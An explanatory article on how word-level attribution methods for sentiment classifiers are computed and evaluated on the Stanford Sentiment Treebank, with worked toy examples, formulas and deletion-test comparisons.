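# Evaluating word-level explanations of sentiment classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

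## The treebank, the classifiers and what a word-level explanation claims

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the tone of a text, most often as "positive" or "negative". Most current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted during training to fit labelled examples, rather than from hand-written rules. A word-level explanation is an attempt to identify the words that led such a network to its prediction, either by scoring every word or by naming a few words that are enough for the prediction. Dozens of methods produce such explanations, and two of them will often pick out different words in the same sentence, so anyone who wants to rely on an explanation has to check it against what the classifier does.

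Researchers have done much of that checking on film reviews, particularly on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short review sentences in which people have rated every phrase.

### The treebank and its versions

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, started from 10,662 snippets that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had published in 2005, taken from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Half of the snippets were labelled positive and half negative, based on the tone of the full review. A parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) split the snippets into 11,855 sentences and turned each sentence into a tree, with single words at the tips, longer phrases above them and the whole sentence at the root, which gave 215,154 distinct phrases in total.

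Three crowd workers then rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. They saw the phrases in random order and out of context, so that the rest of the sentence could not influence the rating. Most workers left the slider at one of five positions and rarely used the extremes, so the team merged the ratings into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The labels therefore reflect how readers understood each phrase in isolation, which is not always what the critic meant. Many whole sentences were rated neutral, although every original snippet had been positive or negative.

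As *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) describes it, the binary version merges the strong and mild labels for each polarity and drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data. People usually call it SST-2 and the five-class version SST-5 or SST-1.

| Version | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, whole sentences | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
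| Binary, whole sentences | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| Binary, as distributed with GLUE | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 (labels hidden) |

The training set in the GLUE copy of the treebank includes phrases as well as sentences, although *GLUE* (2018), the paper that introduced this collection of language tasks for comparing models, describes the sentiment task as using only sentence-level labels. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) counts 67,349 training examples, more than five times the number of sentences in the entire treebank, so the surplus must be phrases. Training on phrases is common (*Learning to Compose over Tree Structures via POS Tags* (2018), for example, states that it does so), but it matters for explanations because the classifier has been trained directly on the polarity of short fragments. GLUE also hides its test labels, and *EmbBERT* (2025), like earlier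 work, uses the validation split as its test set. A reported "SST-2 accuracy" may therefore rest on 872 sentences, where one percentage point is about nine sentences.

Short sentences suit explanation research because a computer can go through every subset of their words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, report an average SST-2 input length of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets of words, while a 200-word review has more than 10^60. The phrase labels also help, since a researcher can look up whether readers found part of a sentence positive and compare that with an explanation, although the comparison may not be fair.

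Short sentences are also harder to classify by counting polarised terms, which are words such as "dreadful" or "gorgeous" that are strongly negative or positive by themselves. Socher and colleagues point out that in a long document, a classifier can ignore word order and do well by relying on a few of these terms. On single sentences, accuracy had stayed under 80% for years before their network reached 85.4%. Most short phrases in the treebank are neutral, and the words around a polarised term can weaken or reverse it. For example, "not terrible" is less bad than "terrible" but isn't praise. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) show a network that labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and they attribute the error to over-sensitivity to polarised terms. They say this is the usual cause of sentiment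 errors, but they give two examples and no count.

IMDB reviews, the other common source, are about ten times as long as the treebank's sentences, and each has only a positive or negative label for the whole review. They also contain obvious clues to the label that a single sentence seldom has. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a phrase like "3 out of 10". A result on one dataset may well not hold on the other.

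### The classifiers

Neural text classifiers first replace each word or token with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred. Training adjusts these numbers so that words with similar effects on the task tend to have similar embeddings. An explanation method can change the numbers slightly or blank them out, and the resulting embedding may not correspond to any real word.

At the other end the network produces a logit for each class, a score that can be any real number. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1:

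P(c) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Here f_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Where a binary classifier has a single logit f, the probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). This function is far from linear, so equal changes in the logit can produce very different changes in the probability. If removing a word lowers f from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and the prediction changes from positive to negative. If removing it lowers f from 5 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953. The same word can therefore look decisive or trivial depending on whether the evaluator measures the logit or the probability, and on how confident the classifier was to begin with.

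Between the embeddings and the logits, the networks differ in how words get to influence one another.

A fully connected network takes a fixed number of words, concatenates their embeddings and passes the result through layers in which every unit connects to every value from the layer before. Each word position has its own connections, so the third word always enters through the same ones. La Malfa and colleagues used versions with 10 to 100 input words.

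A convolutional network slides small filters along the sentence, each covering a few neighbouring words at a time. *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) reports that the first layer of one such sentiment network amounts to a set of detectors for particular words, which makes the network about as close to readable as convolutional networks get.

A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the sentence one word at a time, once from each end, and updates a running summary at each word. "Not" can therefore change the effect of "good" several words later. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used a bidirectional LSTM that scored 82.9% on the binary task but only 46.3% on five classes. Bastings and colleagues trained one that reached 87.8% on SST-2.

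BERT is a transformer, a network in which each token's representation draws on all the other tokens at every layer. Its developers trained it on large amounts of general text, and users then fine-tune it for the task. It reached 93.1% in the same SST-2 comparison.

Decoder language models, the type behind chat assistants, learn to continue a text. To use one as a classifier, a user puts an instruction and the review in a prompt, then reads either the generated answer or the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Because the instruction is part of the input, an attribution method can assign importance to its words instead of the review's. Bastings and colleagues tested only LSTM and BERT models, and their warning that results may differ for networks of another size or design applies fairly strongly to decoders.

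### What the two kinds of explanation claim

An attribution gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) sets out a strict version, in which the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the sentence and its output on a baseline. The baseline is an input that carries no information, such as a row of zeros. A positive score means that the word pushed the model towards the prediction, and a negative score means that it pushed against it. Some popular methods don't require the scores to add up this way and give them no signs, reporting only how sensitive the output is to each word.

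A sufficient subset is a set of words that keeps the prediction unchanged when all the other words are removed or varied in a specified way. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Which subsets qualify depends heavily on how the other words are changed. Camburu and colleagues delete or blank them out. La Malfa and colleagues let the embedding of each one move anywhere within a bounded region and require the same prediction throughout that region.

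The minimal sufficient subset can differ from the set of words with the highest attribution scores, as Camburu and colleagues show with a toy model. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The word "nice" is enough to produce that output, so the minimal sufficient subset is just "nice".

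The attribution uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "good", so it scores 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "nice", so it scores 0.3. The subset and the Shapley values differ more on the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". The subset is "very" and "good", but "nice" has a Shapley value of 0.367, below "good" (0.417) and about three times that of "very" (0.116).

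Neither answer is wrong. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation, because they cover what the model would do on reduced versions of the sentence, and the subset a pointwise explanation, because it covers this sentence as it stands. Each leaves out information. The scores 0.4 and 0.3 don't show that "good" is redundant when "nice" is present. And if a beer review praises the appearance and the smell but not the taste, a model that adds up the three judgements can have a sufficient subset that mentions only the appearance, because the good smell and the bad taste cancel out.

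### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so it is more workable to judge faithfulness by how well an explanation matches the model's reliance on each word. Reliance is the effect a word has on the output, as shown by a stated change to the input.

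Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust those with odd ones, so their decisions improve. The highlights are useful, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They object to human-provided labels of the right answer on similar grounds, since an explanation method ought to work on the model's errors as well as on its successes. This leaves the evaluator with nothing to compare an explanation against, because no list of true reasons exists for an ordinary trained classifier. Arras and colleagues note that when a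 heat-map (a display of word scores as colours) looks strange, either the explanation or the classifier is bad, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the heat-map alone. Even full knowledge of the model would not produce a unique list of reasons, as the "nice" and "good" example shows.

Comparing methods with one another does not help much. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to the same BERT model on one SST-2 sentence. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 is full agreement). They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that most attributions do not measure what would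 happen if someone changed a word. If so, methods may agree only because they share assumptions.

Every test therefore uses a proxy for the missing list. The proxy may be the fall in probability after deleting words, the words that human annotators marked, or an artificial word that the researcher planted in the training data. Bastings and colleagues observe that the proxies in earlier work led to conflicting recommendations, and experiments by Arras and colleagues show how easily that happens. They trained tiny LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence, so that the correct attribution was known. Occlusion, which scores an input by blanking it out and recording the change in output, was almost perfect on addition, but on subtraction it put only about a quarter of the total score on the two numbers that mattered. Another method, gradient × input, passed both tasks. When the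 same team deleted words from treebank sentences, the order reversed. On a scale where random deletion is 0 and the probability version of occlusion is 100, gradient × input scored 66. Occlusion had an advantage there because the test repeats the operation that computes its scores.

### What the explanation is for

The evaluator first decides what the explanation is for, because a method that fails one proxy may still be good enough for a particular job. Jacovi and Goldberg call for this kind of graded standard. They expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and suggest that one might be adequate for film-review sentiment but not for question answering.

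A developer looking for shortcuts, rules such as "3 out of 10 means negative" that fit the training data but may fail elsewhere, will look at the top few words in many reviews. The explanation needs to reliably place the shortcut words there, and the ranking further down hardly matters. Planting a word of known importance tests whether the explanation does this.

An average over the whole test set is weak evidence for debugging a single error, and edits to the sentence in question are much better. The LSTM that Arras and colleagues studied misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the attribution suggested that "fails" had outweighed "never". They then tested altered versions, such as "never engages us", which the model correctly classified as negative. They also advise explaining the class the model predicted rather than the correct one.

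An audit for bias checks whether words that should be irrelevant, such as a director's name, can change the classifier's decision. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if some permitted change to those words alone flips it, and they found that for some sentences every sufficient subset included a proper name. A low attribution score for the name would be weak evidence against bias, since a word that contributes little can still change a close decision.

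## Computing word scores and fixing their settings

Some attribution methods run the classifier on versions of the sentence with words missing. Others use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the embeddings. Still others trace the output back through the network layer by layer. Two methods can give quite different scores even when both are computed correctly. A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows why.

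### Leaving words out

A toy classifier outputs a single logit and labels a sentence positive if the logit is above 0. The logit is the sum of −1 if "not" is present, −2 if "dreadful" is present and a further +4 if both are. Other words add nothing. "Not dreadful" therefore has a logit of −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, and the classifier labels it positive. "Dreadful" alone gives −2, "not" alone gives −1, and a sentence with neither gives 0.

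Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, scores a word by how far the logit falls without it:

score of word i = f_c(x) − f_c(x without word i)

Without "not", the logit falls from 1 to −2, so "not" scores 1 − (−2) = 3. Without "dreadful", it falls from 1 to −1, so "dreadful" scores 1 − (−1) = 2.

The general form of the Shapley values from the "nice" and "good" example is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

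Here n is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that does not include word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Two words have only two orderings:

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "dreadful" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "dreadful" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
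| "dreadful", then "not" | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 3 and "dreadful" a score of 2, while their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how deleting a word changes the full sentence's logit. Shapley values divide the difference between the sentence's logit and that of an empty sentence among the words, so here they add up to 1 − 0 = 1. The leave-one-out scores add up to 5 because each includes the whole +4 that comes from combining the two words. Shapley values give each word half of that 4, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "dreadful" gets −2 + 2 = 0.

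The classifier uses "dreadful" even though the word's average score is zero, since deleting it turns the prediction negative. The word lowers the logit by itself and raises it by the same amount next to "not", so the two effects cancel out in the average. An auditor who wants to know whether one word could change the decision needs the deletion scores, 3 and 2, while someone who wants to account for the whole logit without counting anything twice needs the averages, 1 and 0.

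The case for Shapley values rests on a 1953 theorem, which Sarpong and Commey set out. Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions: they add up to the total, interchangeable words score the same, a word that never changes the output scores zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. But the theorem assumes that v is already defined. A neural network has no built-in way to represent an absent word, so the evaluator has to decide whether to replace the words outside S with zeros, mask tokens or plausible substitutes, and each choice can produce different Shapley values.

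For a 20-word sentence, leave-one-out takes 21 runs of the classifier, one on the full sentence and one with each word removed. Exact Shapley values take about a million runs, one for each subset of the words. Evaluators usually estimate them by adding the words one at a time in random orders and averaging each word's contributions. Quadrupling the number of orderings halves the typical error.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works from random samples as well. It masks random sets of words, records the classifier's output for each version of the sentence and fits a linear formula to the results:

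choose w to minimise Σ_z π(z) [ f_c(z) − w_0 − Σ_i w_i z_i ]² + a penalty for complexity

In this formula, z_i is 1 if version z keeps word i and 0 otherwise, and the fitted weight w_i is the word's score. The function π makes versions count for more the closer they are to the original sentence.

The logit is 1 for "not dreadful", −1 for "not" alone, −2 for "dreadful" alone and 0 for the empty version. If all four versions have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best fit gives "not" a score of 1 and "dreadful" a score of 0, which are the Shapley values. If the empty version has zero weight, the formula fits the other three exactly and gives scores of 3 and 2, which are the leave-one-out scores. As the weight of the empty version decreases, the scores move gradually from the first pair to the second. A LIME score therefore depends on how steeply π falls with distance.

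KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, is the same regression without the penalty and with a particular π. For 20 words, this π gives a version that keeps one word or 19 words nearly 49,000 times the weight of a version that keeps ten. LIME's usual π gives high weight only to versions that keep most of the words, so the two methods generally give different scores even with unlimited samples.

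### Using gradients

Gradients avoid most of these runs. One backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the logit changes with every coordinate of every embedding. For word i these rates form a vector, ∇_i f_c, with as many numbers as the embedding has. The simplest score is the length of that vector:

gradient norm = ‖∇_i f_c(x)‖

The length of the logit's gradient with respect to a word's embedding measures sensitivity, or how strongly the logit would react to a tiny change in the embedding in the most effective direction. Because a length is never negative, this score does not show whether the word supports or opposes the target class.

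Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score:

gradient × input = ∇_i f_c(x) · x_i

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The score is a linear estimate of how far the logit would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, so it approximates occlusion with much less computation. The estimate can be poor because a well-trained network's output may be almost flat around the sentence, which is called saturation. A word can then have a gradient close to zero even though removing it would change the prediction.

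Integrated gradients deal with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the sentence and a baseline b:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∇_i f_c( b + (k/m)(x − b) )

The m points lie on a straight line from the baseline to the sentence. As m grows, the sum of the scores approaches f_c(x) − f_c(b), because the small changes along the line add up to the total change. Sarpong and Commey point out that any path between the two inputs would give the same total, but that each word's share depends on the path.

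To apply these methods to the toy classifier, we can represent the presence of each word with a variable that runs from 0 to 1, a for "not" and d for "dreadful". The logit becomes f = −a − 2d + 4ad. When both variables are 1, the slope is −1 + 4d = 3 for "not" and −2 + 4a = 2 for "dreadful". Multiplying by the inputs leaves these values unchanged, so gradient × input gives the same scores as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients averages each slope as both variables increase together from 0 to 1, which gives the Shapley values, −1 + 4 × ½ = 1 for "not" and −2 + 4 × ½ = 0 for "dreadful".

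The scores match exactly only because the toy logit is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. In a real network, the embeddings have many coordinates and the output is nonlinear, so the scores differ.

### Tracing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the target class, splits it among the units of the layer below, and continues downwards until it reaches the embeddings. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance, R. If unit j's value is a weighted sum, z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, each lower unit receives relevance in proportion to what it put in:

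R_{i←j} = z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) × R_j

The small number ε keeps the result from becoming very large when z_j is close to zero. If two lower units contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with value 2 and relevance 1, they receive relevance of about 1.5 and −0.5. Part of the relevance goes to the bias b_j, so the word scores add up to the logit only approximately.

LSTMs need another rule, because they contain gates. A gate is a unit with a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies another unit's value and so controls how much of it gets through: z_j = z_g × z_s. There is no obvious way to divide the credit for a product. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give the gate nothing and the source unit everything:

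R_g = 0, R_s = R_j

They argue that the gate has already had its effect by this point. A nearly closed gate makes z_j small, so z_j contributes little to the layer above and receives little relevance to pass down. Other researchers have split the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values. But when Arras and colleagues compared four rules on arithmetic tasks in 2019, only the 2017 rule recovered the correct inputs.

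This could be a problem for negation. If an LSTM handles "not good" by using "not" to close a gate on "good", no relevance flows back to "not" through that gate. But in the 2017 heat-maps, "not" receives a clear score whose sign changes with the words that follow, so at least some of its effect in that network must pass through the source units.

LRP and gradient × input give the same scores when ε is zero and the network has no biases and uses only ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input). This equivalence does not hold for LSTMs because of their gates.

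Contextual decomposition, which researchers designed for LSTMs, works forwards. For a chosen word or phrase, it splits the network's final internal state into two parts, h_T = β_T + γ_T, where β_T comes from the phrase and γ_T from the rest of the sentence. With w_c as the output weights for class c, the score is:

score = w_c · β_T

The split requires a linear approximation of the network's nonlinear activation functions. Arras and colleagues suspect it becomes inaccurate when gates are almost fully open or closed. However, the method can score "not dreadful" as a single phrase, which suits a treebank with labelled phrases.

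| Method | What the scores add up to | Runs for a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No fixed total | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | The logit, if the network is linear without biases | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | f_c(x) − f_c(b), approximately | 100 forward, 100 backward (m = 100) |
| Occlusion | No fixed total | 21 forward |
| LIME | No fixed total | 1 forward per sample, often 1,000 or more |
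| Exact Shapley values | f_c(x) minus the output with no words | 1,048,576 forward |
| LRP | The logit, approximately | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Contextual decomposition | The logit, approximately | 20 forward |

Each run of an LSTM also takes longer on a longer text, so the computation needed for occlusion and contextual decomposition grows with the square of the text's length. An IMDB review ten times as long as a treebank sentence needs about a hundred times as much computation.

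### Attention weights

Some networks have an attention layer, whose weights look like a ready-made attribution and take no extra computation to obtain. The layer gives each word position a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the network's internal vectors for those positions.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other word scores in a bidirectional LSTM. On treebank sentences, the average rank correlation (0 is no relation) was about 0.4 with gradients and about 0.33 with leave-one-out. They also showed that very different weights could produce the same output. In one negative film review, the network's own weights were highest on "waste" and a substitute set was highest on "was", but the predicted score stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for that score.

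Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but reject the argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace chose those weights separately for each review and inserted them into the network, whereas a trained network computes its weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They also gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. The simpler network's F1 score on the treebank (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as perfect) was 0.824 with the LSTM's weights, 0.812 with equal weights, and 0.592 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently. The LSTM's weights therefore carry some information about which words matter.

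The low correlations seem the more serious problem for anyone explaining treebank predictions, although neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores provide a ground truth. An attention weight applies to an internal vector, and an LSTM's vector for "dreadful" already includes some information from a neighbouring "not". Jain and Wallace measured a correlation of 0.69 between attention and gradients in a simpler network that doesn't mix neighbouring words in this way. Attention may also be nearly redundant on this data, since the LSTM's F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 when Wiegreffe and Pinter forced it to spread its attention evenly.

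According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a mathematical study from 2024, both sides of the debate over attention as an explanation relied mainly on experiments. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more practical objection from Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked why the faithfulness of attention matters when attribution methods already exist. Unlike raw attention weights, those methods take the whole network into account and can explain a chosen class.

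### "Eastwood"

Trained classifiers produce the same kind of disagreement as the toy one. In the "eastwood" example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm gave the token its highest rank, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and gradient × input and LIME put it last.

This is partly because a gradient can be long and still point away from the word's embedding, or at right angles to it, which makes the norm large but the dot product negative or zero. The model may then be very sensitive to what is in that position even though the name itself did not move its prediction towards the label.

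Anyone can check that both pairs of scores in the toy example are right, but nobody can do that for "eastwood", where some of the disagreement may come from too few LIME samples or a poor baseline. Sarpong and Commey suggest first making sure that the methods explain the same output and score the same units of text, then comparing their baselines and their ways of removing words, and then rerunning each with a larger budget to estimate its error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as real disagreement.

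### Settings to fix and report

The same method name can refer to several different calculations. Bastings and colleagues tested six versions of the gradient score and up to nine of LIME, all consistent with common practice. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, much of which covers choices that a reader cannot work out from a heat-map.

The first setting to fix is the target class. With a single logit, explaining "negative" instead of "positive" only reverses the signs, so "not" and "dreadful" get −3 and −2 from leave-one-out. With five classes, each class has its own logit and its own set of scores. The 2017 heat-maps explain the true class, but the LSTM behind them misclassified more than half of the sentences, so many of the heat-maps explain a class that the model did not predict. These can show which words counted against the correct class, but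 they should not be labelled "why the model predicted this".

The choice between logit and probability affects some methods more than others. For a binary classifier with one logit f and positive probability P, the gradients have a simple relation:

∇_i P = P(1 − P) ∇_i f

The factor P(1 − P) is the same for every word, so it does not change the ranking by gradient norm or gradient × input. The leave-one-out ranking does not change either, because the probability always rises with the logit. Integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values combine outputs from several inputs with different values of P, so their rankings can change. On the toy classifier, Shapley values for the probability are 0.19 for "not" and 0.04 for "dreadful", so "dreadful" now gets a little credit. Bastings and colleagues likewise measured a clear effect for integrated gradients and little effect for the other gradient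 methods.

With five classes, even the simple methods are affected, because each class's probability depends on all five logits. A word that raises the logits for "positive" and "very positive" equally may barely change either probability.

Evaluators have used zero vectors, average embeddings, padding tokens and mask tokens as baselines. None of these is sure to be neutral, because a network may give a confident prediction even for a row of zeros. The scores then describe the difference from that prediction, so it helps to report the baseline's own output. In the toy classifier, switching to a baseline that already contains "not" changes the integrated gradients score of "not" from 1 to 0 and that of "dreadful" from 0 to 1 − (−1) = 2, because the input is now compared with the sentence "not" and differs from it only in "dreadful".

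The number of steps, m, matters because integrated gradients are computed approximately. The formula above gives the toy words scores of 1 + 2/m and 2/m. One step gives 3 and 2, the same scores as gradient × input. Ten steps give 1.2 and 0.2, and a hundred give 1.02 and 0.02. The evaluator can detect the error without knowing the exact scores, because the scores should add up to f_c(x) − f_c(b). At ten steps they add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

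Sampled Shapley values pass that check no matter how few orderings the evaluator draws, because the contributions in each ordering add up to the total. The check doesn't apply to LIME, whose scores don't have to add up to a total. For both methods, the evaluator has to repeat the calculation with new random samples and see whether the top words stay the same.

Gradient methods also need a rule for turning each word's gradient vector into one number. If the gradient for a word is (3, −3), the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) is 6, the L2 norm (the vector's length) is about 4.2, and the mean is 0. Taking the mean therefore makes a word to which the model is highly sensitive appear irrelevant. Bastings and colleagues found the mean to be a poor choice for BERT. Reports should avoid the phrase "mean gradient" by itself, since some researchers average the absolute values, which gives the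 same ranking as L1.

BERT splits many rare words into pieces and the methods score each piece, so the piece scores must also be combined into a word score. Adding them is natural for signed scores that divide up a total. Arras and colleagues similarly add the scores of an embedding's coordinates to get the word's score. Adding gradient norms is harder to defend because it favours words with many pieces, but averaging them can give a low score to a word with one important piece and several unimportant ones.

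For occlusion, the evaluator should remove all pieces of a word together. If "not" and "dreadful" were two pieces of one word, removing both would lower the logit from 1 to 0, giving the word a score of 1, but their separate scores add up to 5. Whatever the rule, scores for pieces and whole words aren't comparable unless the report states how it converted one to the other.

Finally, readers need to know whether the scores have signs. Arras and colleagues scored every word in the 2,210 test sentences for the class "very positive" and listed the ten highest under each method. The squared gradient norm, which is never negative, gave a list that includes "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". LRP, whose scores are signed, gave one that includes "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". Both lists contain "wall". Arras and colleagues call the LRP list more reliable, but that is a judgement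 of plausibility. The gradient list may be accurate too, since a model's logit for "very positive" can be very sensitive to "mournfully".

Evaluators also have to choose whether to sort signed scores by their signed or absolute values. Sorting by signed value puts the words that most supported the target class first, while sorting by absolute value puts the words with the largest magnitudes first, including those that counted against the class. Keeping the "top 20%" of words from a mixed review could therefore produce two different rationales from the same scores.

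## Deleting words and measuring the change in prediction

If an attribution ranks the words of a review correctly, deleting the highest-ranked words should change the classifier's output more than deleting the lowest-ranked ones. The deletion test checks whether this happens and requires no human labels of which words matter.

### The procedure and its formulas

The evaluator scores the words on the full sentence and sorts them from highest to lowest. They delete the top word, run the classifier on the remaining ones and record how much the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen. Then they delete the top two words, the top three and so on, without rescoring the remaining words. The average fall over these steps is the result for one sentence, and the average over many sentences is the result for the attribution method.

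Two widely used measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets in which human annotators marked the rationales. Both apply to a single rationale R, such as the top 20% of the words. With p_c as the probability of the predicted class c:

comprehensiveness = p_c(x) − p_c(x without R)

sufficiency score = p_c(x) − p_c(R alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the important words should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should support it. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a high score means the words are not sufficient.

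The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) covers the whole ranking instead of one rationale:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_{k=1..N} [ p_c(x) − p_c(x without the top k words) ]

N is the number of words. On a plot of the probability against k, the formula gives the average gap between the curve and a horizontal line at the original probability. If words are deleted from the bottom of the ranking upwards, the same formula measures sufficiency, because the top words are deleted last. Lower values are then better.

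Evaluators don't all average over the same values of k. A common choice is the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, which for a 20-word treebank sentence means 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words. Rounding 0.2 up to 1 counts the top word twice, and rounding it down to 0 adds a step that deletes no words. Two results with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

The toy classifier gives "not dreadful" a logit of 1, which is a probability of 0.731 for "positive". Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.119, so the word passes the comprehensiveness test with a score of 0.612. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.269, which turns the prediction negative, so the word fails the sufficiency test with a score of 0.462.

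"Not" is still a better choice than "dreadful", which does worse on both measures (0.462 and 0.612). No single word could have passed both tests, because the positive prediction needs the combination. The poor sufficiency score therefore reflects how the classifier works rather than a mistake in the ranking.

The opposite pattern appears in the "nice" and "good" example from Camburu and colleagues. The word "nice" alone is enough to produce the model's output of 0.7, so its sufficiency score is 0, the best possible. But when "nice" is deleted, "good" keeps the output at 0.6, so comprehensiveness is only 0.1. Low comprehensiveness can mean that another word also supports the prediction, and a high sufficiency score can mean that the word affects the prediction only in combination with another.

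For the full ranking, the toy classifier gives these results:

| Deletion order | Fall after one word | Fall after two words | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "dreadful" | 0.612 | 0.231 | 0.421 |
| "dreadful", then "not" | 0.462 | 0.231 | 0.347 |

Deleting both words lowers the predicted probability less than deleting one, because the toy classifier gives an empty sentence a probability of 0.5. The last step is the same for every ranking, so even the worse order scores 0.347, which looks good unless the reader knows that the best possible score is 0.421.

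Confident predictions also count for little in these averages, because the same fall in the logit changes their probability much less.

### Deleting words from treebank sentences

Arras and colleagues ran the deletion test with their bidirectional LSTM on the five-class treebank and measured accuracy instead of probability. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, computed every score for the true class, deleted one, two or three words per sentence, and joined the remaining words. Setting the chosen words' embeddings to zero instead of deleting the words gave similar results.

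They began with the sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and deleted the highest-scored words first. If the scores are right, the LSTM's accuracy should drop quickly. They then took the misclassified sentences and deleted the lowest-scored words first. Most of these words had negative scores, so deleting them should correct some of the errors.

The team put the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion by the probability version of occlusion is 100. Higher is better in both columns:

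| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores deleted | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, all relevance to the source unit | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (logit) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient norm | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
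| LRP, split by absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations are below 16 points in the first column and below 5 in the second. The top four methods score between 92 and 100, so the differences are too small to rank them, although the gap between them and gradient × input is more convincing. The choice of LRP rule matters more than most choices between methods. The rule that gives a gate no relevance scores 97, while the rule that splits relevance equally between gate and source does no better than chance.

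The squared gradient norm does worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences because it is never negative. Its lowest scores go to words that hardly affect the output, such as "the", and deleting those corrects few errors, while random deletion sometimes removes a word that contributed to the mistake.

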